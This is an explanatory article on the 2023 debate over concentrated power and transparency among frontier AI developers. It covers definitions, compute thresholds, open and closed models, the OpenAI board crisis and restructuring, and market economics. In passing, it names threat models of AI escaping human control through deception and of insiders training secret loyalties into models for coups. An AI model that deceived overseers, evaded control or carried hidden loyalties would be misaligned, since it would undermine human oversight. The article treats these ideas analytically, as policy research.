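# Concentration of power and transparency among AI developers: the regulatory debate of 2023

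## The AI developers and the policy events of 2023

In 2023 a handful of companies, nearly all of them American, built the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and governments began to write rules for them. Critics complained that too few companies controlled the technology and that those companies published less and less about how they made it. Officials, researchers and the companies proposed remedies, including voluntary promises, reporting duties, licences, competition law and the free release of models. Most of these remedies depend on distinguishing ordinary models from those that need closer scrutiny, so the debate was partly about how to define the latter.

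### Foundation models and frontier models

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a paper by researchers at Stanford University, introduced the term *foundation model* for a model that learns from broad data and can then be adapted to a wide range of tasks. The learning usually comes in two stages. During pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. The text supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label it by hand, which is why the data can be so broad. During fine-tuning, the developer or a customer trains the model further on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as answering questions or writing code. Training adjusts the model's parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that store what it has learned. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters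 and did a passable job on many tasks for which nobody had explicitly trained it.

A developer is a company or group that trains a foundation model, and far more companies build on such models than train them. Snapchat's chatbot, for instance, ran on OpenAI's ChatGPT. The short version of *AI Foundation Models* (2023), a report by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), put the number of foundation models released since 2018 at around 160. Not all of these were still in use, and few caused much concern.

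In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined the narrower term *frontier model* as a highly capable foundation model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples include helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, and escaping human control by deception. The definition covers models that are not known to have such capabilities. Anderljung and colleagues did not think that the models on the market in 2023 had them. But nobody could reliably predict which model would acquire them, so the paper advised regulators to assume that the next generation might.

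In a joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, four companies defined frontier models as large-scale models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. Read literally, this definition excludes every model already on sale, and it does not mention danger. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their own definition was too imprecise for a regulation. The term now generally means a foundation model that is at or near the highest capability of its time and might therefore be capable of severe harm.

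President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), used another name, "dual-use foundation model". It defined this as a model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks and the evasion of human control as examples. All three appear in the list that Anderljung and colleagues had published in July, which also contains the order's phrase "through means of deception". The order omitted only their fourth example, personalised disinformation. Both sets of drafters may have drawn on the same advisers. Either way, wording that employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and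 Microsoft had helped to write, alongside academics and think-tank researchers, appeared in the executive order within four months.

President Donald Trump's administration rescinded that order on 20 January 2025, but the vocabulary remained in use. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 order creates a category of "covered frontier models" for voluntary oversight, without requiring licences.

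### Training compute

Capabilities are hard to measure before a model exists. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is much easier to work out in advance, and Anderljung and colleagues suggested using a very large amount of it as a first filter for identifying frontier models. A compute threshold is a stated amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies.

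For models of this kind, researchers commonly estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust the parameter. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives both numbers for Meta's model of the same name. The largest version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which comes to about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. The paper also reports 1,720,320 hours of work by Nvidia A100 chips. At the chip's advertised peak of 312 trillion operations a second, that is at most 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations, so the chips would have run at a little over 40% of their peak, which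 is plausible.

The clause of Biden's order on foreign customers of American cloud companies set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, about 120 times the estimated compute used to train Llama 2. The threshold was meant for future models and was only a rough measure, since better data or algorithms can improve a model's performance without more compute, as Anderljung and colleagues pointed out.

### Open-weight and closed models

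Llama 2 was the leading open-weight model of 2023, meaning that outsiders could download its parameters and run the model on their own machines. Meta released it in July in three sizes, for research and commercial use, but held back a fourth, of 34 billion parameters, because it had not had time to test that version sufficiently for harmful behaviour. Meta disclosed little about the training data, describing it only as a new mix from publicly available sources. It also required the largest firms, those whose services had more than 700 million monthly users, to get a separate licence. The CMA therefore distinguished Llama 2 from models with few or no restrictions on use, such as the United Arab Emirates' Falcon.

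OpenAI released GPT-4 in March as a closed model, which outsiders could use only through a service run by OpenAI or its partner Microsoft. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for giving no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute, data or training method. As a result, outsiders could not repeat the Llama 2 calculation above for GPT-4.

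A developer keeps much more control over a closed model than over one whose weights it has released. OpenAI could block a user, change its prices or withdraw GPT-4. Meta could not recall Llama 2 weights that thousands of people had already downloaded, or stop those people from training the safeguards away. GPT-4 also did better on the tests that Touvron and colleagues listed. It scored 86.4% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions across many subjects, against 68.9% for Llama 2, and 67.0% against 29.9% on a test of writing computer code.

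### The developers and their backers

In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) ranked OpenAI as the clear market leader in mid-2023. Google DeepMind, which Google had formed that year by merging its two AI laboratories, came second, and they named Anthropic as the other notable company at the frontier. Behind these three, they found a more active field with many open models, including Meta's.

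| Developer | Known in 2023 for | Release | Large backers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, ChatGPT | Closed | Microsoft |
| Google DeepMind | PaLM 2 | Closed | Alphabet (Google's parent company and DeepMind's owner) |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 | Closed | Alphabet, Amazon, Salesforce, Zoom |
| Meta | Llama 2 | Open-weight | None; Meta paid for it from its own revenue |
| Inflection AI | Pi, a chatbot | Closed | Microsoft, Nvidia |
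| Cohere | Models for businesses | Mainly closed | Nvidia, Oracle, Salesforce |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Falcon | Open-weight | Government of Abu Dhabi |

According to the UK Competition and Markets Authority, Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI over three rounds, most of it in January 2023. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission put the total investment in the three biggest partnerships (Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google each with Anthropic) at more than $20 billion. Microsoft, Amazon and Google also developed their own AI models, so each was financing a competitor.

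### A timeline of 2023

- 14 March: OpenAI released GPT-4.
- 22 March: The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
- 16 May: Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models.
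- 21 July: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) on testing, security and public reporting.
- 26 July: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and shared practice.
- 18 September: Britain's competition regulator published its review of foundation models, together with seven draft principles, the CMA's *Proposed principles to guide competitive AI markets and protect consumers*.
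- October: University researchers scored developers on how much they disclosed, in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023).
- 30 October: Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which included reporting duties for developers of very large models.
- 30 October: The governments of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, issued a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.
- 1–2 November: The British government hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a joint declaration.
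- 8 December: Negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member states reached political agreement on the EU AI Act, a binding law with duties for developers of foundation models.

The Forum's four founders were the same companies whose chief executives had met Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris in May, according to the White House.

### Two groups of critics

The best-known warnings of the year came from researchers worried about catastrophic harm. The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) described an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could understand or reliably control. It called for a public and verifiable pause, and for a government moratorium if the companies would not agree to one. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. The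 letter also called for new regulatory authorities and tracking of large pools of computing power. It eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

A one-sentence statement released on 30 May ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 350 people signed it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research, as well as Altman and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, both of whom were building the models in question.

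Other scholars and campaigners cared more about corporate power and harm already under way. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had co-written a critical paper on large language models in 2021, known as "Stochastic Parrots", which the Future of Life Institute cited in support of the pause. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause” letter*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) objected that the pause letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. They named the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft", the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power among a few people. They wanted the workers, artists and migrants affected by these systems to have a say in the rules.

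The two groups agreed on more than their tone suggests. The pause letter's signatories had written that decisions about such systems "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", and Gebru and colleagues quoted that line with approval. Both groups wanted watermarks or similar marks on synthetic media and legal liability for companies whose systems cause harm, and neither accepted that the race between companies was inevitable.

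Critics distrusted the motives behind the letter. Gebru and colleagues traced it to longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future, and called this a dangerous ideology. They argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerates what the products can do and shifts responsibility from the builders to the machines. In *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell told Reuters that the letter put forward a view of AI that benefits the institute's supporters. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. The Frontier Model Forum, which appeared in July, gave the suspicion a firmer basis. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, described it as perhaps the first true AI lobby.

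The suspicion only partly fits the pause letter, though. A halt would have delayed OpenAI's next model, but it would also have kept any rival from overtaking GPT-4 for six months. Gebru and colleagues extended their distrust to academics, whom they called "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley", and much of the research did have industry funding. The Brookings Institution, which published Vipra and Korinek's study, discloses support from Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon, but states that donations do not influence its findings.

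People worried about catastrophe objected mostly to the timing of rules built only around documented harms. Anderljung and colleagues wanted many safety duties to apply before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous, which such rules cannot do. They also wrote that the risks of current systems needed urgent attention, and that rules for frontier models should add to that work. In October the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth-led campaign group, asked in a joint letter for American policies against both present harms and future threats.

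The two groups still differed on who should receive the information. The pause letter's signatories relied on external audits, conducted by people the developer does not control, and on regulatory visibility, which gives information to a public authority but not necessarily to the public. Gebru and colleagues wanted a law requiring companies to document and disclose their training data and model architectures, details that OpenAI had withheld for GPT-4 two weeks earlier.

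## What was meant by concentration of power

Both groups of critics objected to concentrated power, but did not always mean the same thing by it. The complaint could be that a company dominated a market, shaped the law in its own favour, or risked the safety of people who were not its customers. In the most pessimistic forecasts, whoever controlled the best AI would rule everyone else. Writers in 2023 often treated these complaints as one, although they differ in who holds the power, over whom, and what harm results.

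| Sense | Who holds the power | Over whom | By what means | Harm feared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market power | Large technology companies | Customers, start-ups and rival developers | Control of data, computing power and routes to users | Dependence, less choice, failures that spread |
| Political influence | The same companies | Lawmakers and regulators | Lobbying, expertise, appeals to national security | Weak rules, or rules that suit the companies |
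| Decisions without a mandate | Executives and directors of AI developers | Everyone exposed to the risk | Choosing what to train and release | People bear dangers they never accepted |
| AI as an instrument of rule | A company, a government, or a small group inside either | A whole population | Surveillance, persuasion, autonomous weapons, AI workers | A lasting loss of self-government |

These can occur separately. For example, a firm that sold nearly all the world's transcription software would have market power but endanger almost nobody. A laboratory with few customers and no lobbyists could still release a model that helps someone build a weapon.

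### Market power

*AI Now 2023 Landscape* (Kak and Myers West, 2023), published four weeks after the release of GPT-4, described the technology industry's economic and political power as the core problem that AI presents. Kak and Myers West wrote it for the AI Now Institute, an American research group, some of whose members had recently advised the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Under the heading "There is no AI without Big Tech", they argued that AI depends on resources that a handful of companies own. They used "Big Tech" to mean chiefly Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft.

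Kak and Myers West's argument starts from developers' need for data and computing power. The largest companies already hold vast records of how people behave, gathered through their own products and by buying other firms. Only a few companies run the data centres on which developers train large models, so a start-up usually rents servers from a company it may hope to compete with. Kak and Myers West called such start-ups "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech", and expected most of them to end up looking for a buyer among the same few firms. The owner of a scarce resource can also withhold it, and they gave the example of Microsoft, which had reportedly threatened to restrict access to its Bing search data for customers who used it to build rival AI products.

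When much of an economy rents computing services from one supplier, that supplier can charge high prices, and its mistakes can also disrupt many customers at once. In 2017, a typing error led to a failure in Amazon's storage service that took several hospital and healthcare systems offline.

The claim that there is "no AI without Big Tech" is too strong if applied to every foundation model, since the government of Abu Dhabi financed Falcon. It fits OpenAI and Anthropic much better, because they relied on their large backers for computing power as well as money.

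According to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), dependence becomes harmful when people affected by a decision cannot understand it, negotiate its terms, change provider or get anyone to review it. This test is more demanding than asking whether a rival product exists. A worker whose employer uses AI to monitor staff gains little if three competing monitoring systems are on the market.

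### Political influence

Kak and Myers West treated economic and political power as one problem, because profits pay for lobbying and favourable laws protect profits. They described several ways in which companies turn one kind of power into the other. Politicians had come to regard AI companies as strategic assets in a race with China, which policy should help and never restrain. Companies had also sought clauses in trade agreements that would make some national regulation presumptively illegal.

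The subtlest method is to support a weak version of a measure to head off a strong one. Many campaigners in Washington State wanted to ban police use of facial recognition. Microsoft backed a law that required audits and consultation instead, and the law passed. This example explains why the AI Now Institute distrusted companies that asked for regulation, which several AI developers did a few weeks later. But it does not prove that Microsoft's support made the law weak, since a ban might have failed anyway.

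By 2026 both the companies' access to government and the limits of that access were clearer. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, described how the heads of the leading developers signed a voluntary agreement to regulate themselves at a White House lunch in late September. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also setting up a standards body that they would fund. Yet President Trump had threatened the same companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow AI development, and the FTC was investigating several of them. Concentration can therefore also give the government influence over the companies, since it can steer an industry more easily when it has to persuade only a few executives.

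### Decisions without a public mandate

The pause letter raised a separate objection to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", which could apply even to a developer that dominated no market and employed no lobbyists. A release can endanger people who have never used the product, and they can't influence the decision by refusing to buy it or by voting. The objection holds even if the executive decides wisely, because the executive may still have had no right to make the decision alone.

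In an October 2026 interview, Altman argued that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. "Nobody elected Altman to make that choice," Austin replied, citing polls in which 63% of Americans favoured a pause in AI development and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed progress. Such polls show that the public's preferences differ from the industry's, but not what the public would choose after hearing the drawbacks of a pause.

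Publishing a model's rules does not resolve the concern about concentrated power. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) examines the document in which Anthropic sets out how its model Claude should behave. In one passage, Anthropic instructs Claude to imagine the reaction of "a thoughtful senior Anthropic employee". Anyone can read this instruction, but nobody outside the company authorised that employee to be the standard. Anthropic researchers had earlier asked members of the public to help write such principles, and the results differed from the company's. Public participation is therefore feasible, but it remains unclear which public should take part when a model has users all over the world.

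Several developers offered corporate structures as a substitute for a public mandate. These structures would let someone overrule the pursuit of profit, and OpenAI's was the best known.

### The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit organisation. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take investors' money, and OpenAI (2019) explained how the mission would continue to take priority. The non-profit's board controlled the subsidiary. Investors agreed in writing that the company's duty to its Charter, a statement of its mission, came before their returns. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on questions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

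By November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked for OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman (the chairman and president) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist). The others were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

The board also held an unusual power over Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. VentureBeat reported shortly before the crisis that the directors would decide when the company had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Microsoft's licence covered only technology from before that point. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had recently cited OpenAI's non-profit ownership as a reason to trust it more than Meta. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, was less comfortable with the arrangement and thought it could lead to a "big dispute"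 between the mission and Microsoft's interests.

On 17 November the board dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. OpenAI (2023) said the board dismissed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, which hindered their oversight of the company. It gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

The dismissal took legal effect at once, but it failed over the next four days because the directors depended on people they could not command. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and Brockman. *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (The Irish Times, 2023) reported that by the end of Monday 20 November, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the remaining directors resigned. Fortune (2023) reported that venture capital firms with hundreds of millions of dollars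 in OpenAI could lose everything, and that one of them had apparently helped to draft the staff petition. Many employees also had money at stake, because they held a share in the company's returns and OpenAI had been seeking a sale of existing shares at a valuation of up to $90 billion.

In their letter, OpenAI's employees alleged that the directors had said that destroying the company would be consistent with its mission (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). This sounded absurd to staff and investors, but OpenAI had told investors in 2019 that the mission came first, even if they lost their entire stake. The board could keep that promise only if it was able to let the company fail.

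Even Emmett Shear, the board's own replacement for Altman, threatened to resign unless the directors produced evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a newsletter report. Shear had taken over from Murati on 19 November. On 21 November OpenAI agreed to take Altman back. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept a seat on the new board.

The main inquiry into Altman's dismissal from OpenAI attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The law firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents for the review, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The lawyers found that the directors had acted within their powers, though Altman's conduct had not obliged them to remove him. They also found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or any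 warning to important partners, and had not expected to destabilise the company. These findings do not support the common view of the dismissal as a failed attempt to stop dangerous AI. The review is not a neutral history, because a committee of the new board commissioned it and released only a summary. Still, nobody has shown that a particular model prompted the dismissal.

The crisis is therefore good evidence about one kind of internal check but not about others. A legal right to dismiss the chief executive gives a board little power if nearly all the staff can leave together and a rich company is waiting to hire them. The crisis did not test whether a board could block the release of one dangerous model for reasons that its own engineers accepted. Nor would a victory for the directors have given them a public mandate, because the board chose its own members and the power to decide for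 everyone would have stayed with four people the public had not elected.

### OpenAI's restructuring

Altman's return left the non-profit in legal control. News of a plan to end that control first emerged in September 2024, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. In December, OpenAI (2024) argued publicly for a new structure in which the business's success would sustain the non-profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware then spent months negotiating with the company. California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had won concessions on safety and on the use of charitable assets.

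Taylor (2025), the chair of the board, announced the outcome on 28 October 2025 in *Built to benefit everyone*. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to pursue a stated mission as well as profit. The deal removed the caps on investors' returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation owned 26% of the business when the deal closed, Microsoft owned roughly 27%, and employees and other investors owned the rest. The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, pointed out that a special class of shares preserves this power even if the Foundation sells its whole stake. The board's declaration of AGI would no longer end Microsoft's access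 unless an independent panel of experts confirmed it.

Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the agreement with California gives the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee a new power to halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Ordinarily, though, a group of employees advises on a model's risks and Altman, the chief executive, decides, so the committee has to step in against a decision he has already made.

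Its members would also need some distance from the business, and most of the Foundation's directors have little. By October 2026, nine of its 11 directors also voted on the company's board, which the campaigners' *OpenAI Report Card* treats as a built-in conflict of interest. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance", but an independent check more or less consists of such fragmentation.

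Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, asked a court to rule that the company had betrayed its non-profit origins. In May 2026 the jury rejected his claims because he had sued too late, and did not decide whether the betrayal had occurred (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The jury was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the case (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, a legal commentary from the University of Western Australia, presents the case as a sign of how hard it is for private individuals to enforce a non-profit's duties.

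Anthropic tried another design, in which a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can appoint four of its seven directors, while the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Stokel-Walker found that the company's 2026 share prospectus did not make clear who makes the final decision on releasing a dangerous model. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compared both companies with Google, an ordinary for-profit business, and concluded that all three settle conflicts in favour of financial interest. That conclusion may be too sweeping, because outsiders rarely learn that a company has cancelled a release, and the law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that these companies have to publish very little about their governance.

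### Very capable AI as an instrument of rule

In its most extreme sense, concentration of power meant using AI to govern people who cannot remove their rulers. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gave the standard account that year. Dictators have always needed huge numbers of willing helpers to watch, censor and police everybody else. AI surveillance, persuasion and autonomous weapons could let a much smaller group do that work. Such a regime might also last longer. Many past regimes fell at a moment of weakness, such as the dictator's death, and AI systems could provide continuity through it.

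They also warned that a corporation with sufficiently capable AI could manipulate its customers and drown out citizens in politics. They feared *lock-in*, the permanent fixing of a set of rulers or values. If developers had trained powerful AI in the 1960s, they observed, it would have absorbed moral views that many people then accepted. A society run by such systems might have found those views hard to abandon.

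Concentration of power does not require an AI system to disobey anyone, and an obedient system is more useful to a tyrant than an unreliable one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) accordingly lists power concentration and value lock-in as systemic risks, separate from the danger that AI pursues goals of its own.

Market power can make government repression easier. Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich (2024), in *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access*, argued that even a company that behaves responsibly can become a tool of repression, because an autocratic government only needs to take over the controls the company has already centralized.

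In their 2025 paper *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made the general worry more specific. They argued that, without AI, anyone who wants to seize a state needs soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and each of them can refuse, leak the plan or desert. Once AI systems can do those people's jobs, a would-be ruler no longer needs their consent. Davidson explained the argument at length in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

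Davidson and colleagues identified three ways in which this could become dangerous. A head of state or chief executive might replace human staff with AI systems openly loyal to one person. Someone inside a developer might train a secret loyalty into a model, which armed forces and ministries would then install without knowing it. Or a small group might keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, persuade and break into computer networks faster than anyone else could respond. Hendrycks and colleagues had mostly described how an existing regime might entrench itself, and the later paper added how a few people not yet in full control might gain it.

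### The charge of speculation

Critics of corporate power were impatient with such scenarios. Kak and Myers West complained in 2023 that excitement about AI was drawing energy towards "far-off hypotheticals". Their complaint applies to coups, though it was not specifically about them, because rule by AI remains hypothetical while market power and lobbying can already be observed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects more precisely that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why courts, elections, rivals and other correctives would fail.

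The argument about coups is strongest on that last point, because it explains how automation would remove a check on power, the ability of ordinary people to withhold their work. OpenAI's crisis shows how much that ability can matter. The employees beat the board because the company was worth little without them. If AI systems had been doing most of the research, a threat by 747 people to leave would have carried much less weight, whichever side they took.

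Expert opinion gives the worry limited support. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, respondents put the chance of catastrophic harm from the centralisation of power at 18% for 2025–2030 if current practice continued, close to the 21% they gave for weapons and cyberattacks. But the survey's definition of power centralisation included unfair distribution of benefits and rising inequality, so an expert could have given a high figure without expecting a coup.

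Davidson and his co-authors describe a plausible mechanism, but there is no recorded case of it and no reliable way to estimate its likelihood. They argue for acting early because later action would be difficult. For example, inspecting a model for secret loyalties would be no use after the army that relies on it had taken over the capital.

### Remedies that work against one another

Competition law is the obvious remedy for market power. Kak and Myers West wanted regulators to block mergers that add to a company's store of data, and legislators to limit how much data companies may collect. If this worked, more companies could build capable models, but this would give none of them a public mandate, and a pause would be harder to arrange because more companies would have to agree to it. Wider access to powerful AI also makes its use harder to monitor, which is why *How Could AI Eliminate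 Humanity?* treats neither concentration nor wide access as automatically safe.

The AI Now Institute favoured rules that leave companies little to negotiate, as a way to limit their political influence. It wanted to ban some uses outright, such as emotion recognition at work, and to require companies to show that a product is fit for release, as makers of medicines must. Such a requirement would burden the companies with the most lawyers least, and the same concern led to the fear that large developers would capture a licensing system.

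If the complaint is that AI developers lack a public mandate, the remedy is a public body with the authority to decide how models should behave. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* suggests public participation in writing the principles for AI systems, institutions to interpret them in particular cases, and a requirement that developers train frontier models accordingly. But an office with authority over how every frontier model behaves would be very valuable to a government that intended to stay in power permanently.

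Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists, so they proposed requiring developers to check customers' identities and to prove that a model poses minimal risk before releasing its weights. They admitted that such restrictions, if they went too far, would leave the technology with the few companies and governments best placed to abuse it. So they also asked for democratic control, strong checks and balances, and no more surveillance than safety requires.

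Davidson and his co-authors proposed a middle course between general release and exclusive control, in which several independent institutions would have access to the same advanced capabilities so that no single group gets far ahead. They also wanted developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup, and they wanted models to be audited for secret loyalties. Kak and Myers West wanted governments to stop treating audits as the main answer to harmful AI, because audits don't change the imbalance of power between companies and the public. The two positions are compatible, since an audit might well find a hidden loyalty in a model without reducing its owner's market share.

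## Why frontier development gathers in a few firms

How much competition law can do about market power depends partly on why so few companies build frontier models. A regulator can forbid conduct that keeps rivals out, but that will not produce many more developers if training costs so much that the market has room for only a few. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek found that both conduct and costs limited the number of developers, and they treated costs as the more basic cause.

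### The cost of training and the cost of use

A developer pays for most of a foundation model before anyone uses it. These fixed costs include computing power, data, staff and energy. Vipra and Korinek cited an estimate of more than $100 million for training GPT-4. Fine-tuning a finished model for one business customer costs far less, and the customer usually supplies the data. Answering one more question costs very little. Soon after ChatGPT's release, Altman put the computing cost at "single-digit cents" per chat.

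The average cost of a query is therefore

$$AC = \frac{F}{q} + c$$

where *F* is the fixed cost, *q* is the number of queries the model answers over its life, and *c* is the cost of answering one query. The first column of costs below uses *F* = $100 million, the reported minimum for GPT-4. The second supposes a model ten times as expensive. Both assume that *c* is $0.01, which is purely illustrative and not a figure from OpenAI.

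| Queries answered | Average cost if *F* = $100 million | Average cost if *F* = $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | $1.01 | $10.01 |
| 1 billion | $0.11 | $1.01 |
| 10 billion | $0.02 | $0.11 |
| 100 billion | $0.011 | $0.02 |

A newcomer with an equally good model and 100 million queries would have an average cost of $1.01 per query, about 50 times that of a leader with 10 billion. The newcomer could not charge close to $1.01, because customers could go to the leader. When training becomes ten times as expensive, a developer needs ten times as many queries to keep the same average cost, so entry gets harder with each generation of models.

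Economists call a market a natural monopoly if one firm can supply it more cheaply than several could. Vipra and Korinek saw a tendency towards this in the most capable models, since training several large models to do the same work duplicates the expense. But the market might still support more than one firm, because in the formula a developer's average cost cannot fall below *c*, however many queries it answers. Suppose customers want 30 billion queries and *F* is $100 million. One supplier would have an average cost of about 1.3 cents per query, while three equal suppliers would each have an average cost of 2 cents. A company could survive that disadvantage if some customers preferred its product. In a 2024 revision of their paper, Vipra and Korinek predicted a tendency towards "concentration" where they had earlier written "natural monopoly".

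The leaders' prices made entry harder still. Anthropic and Google offered their chatbots for free in mid-2023, which Vipra and Korinek called a clear case of selling below cost. A newcomer would have had to match that price without a rich parent company or investor to cover the loss. Selling below cost to drive out rivals can be illegal, but a regulator has to prove that intent, and a new company might set the same price just to gain users quickly.

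### Many uses and an early start

A single foundation model can plan a holiday or look for errors in computer code with only minor changes. Economists call the saving from using one asset in several lines of business an economy of scope. This raises *q* in the formula because the developer collects queries from every industry, whereas a company that trains a model only for lawyers has to recover all of *F* from lawyers.

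Being first also helps, though Vipra and Korinek did not expect an early lead to last by itself. They drew on older research in which the value of moving first depends on how quickly the technology advances and the market grows. They judged that the market for foundation models was growing fast while the technology advanced in occasional jumps, so the leader would have to keep spending on products, marketing and distribution, and on the research behind the next jump. They added that if models learned to improve themselves, progress would become fast and continuous, and only companies that invested even more in advance would stay ahead.

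Being first in research did not make Google the market leader. Its engineers invented the Transformer, the design on which nearly all large language models depend, but OpenAI was the first to turn it into a popular product. According to the 2024 revision, OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold services based on OpenAI's models, took 69% of all spending on generative AI in 2023, while Google took 7%. Google had no model comparable to GPT-4 on the market until December 2023.

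### Scarce computing power, data and people

Researchers had found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between training compute and model performance. A company deciding whether to enter the market could therefore predict roughly what performance its money would buy, but it could not catch up without spending a great deal. Microsoft reportedly spent $1.2 billion on a supercomputer to train and run OpenAI's models.

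Vipra and Korinek saw the cost of future, larger models as the serious barrier to entry, and did not think that costs at the 2023 level would keep determined rivals out for long. Spending on compute for frontier models had roughly tripled each year, and published estimates usually counted only the final training run, not the trial runs needed to find a design that works. Nearly all developers also depended on Nvidia, which sold an estimated 98% of the graphics processors in data centres, the chips that most developers use for training.

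Anyone could collect text from the public internet, but not the private records that the largest technology companies had built up. Developers who lack data can have models generate training text or practise against themselves, but both methods use more computing power, which is also scarce.

Few people could build frontier models, and new experts take years to train. A newcomer usually had to hire from the leaders, and Vipra and Korinek assumed that most researchers would want a large pay rise before moving to a company behind their own. Good engineers also cut computing costs by making training more efficient, which pushes their pay up further.

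These shortages were all less severe for companies content to stay behind the frontier. Smaller models need fewer chips, and many more engineers know how to build such models. Vipra and Korinek therefore predicted that a few companies would sell the most capable models and the rest would compete intensely with one another.

### How secrecy became a barrier to entry

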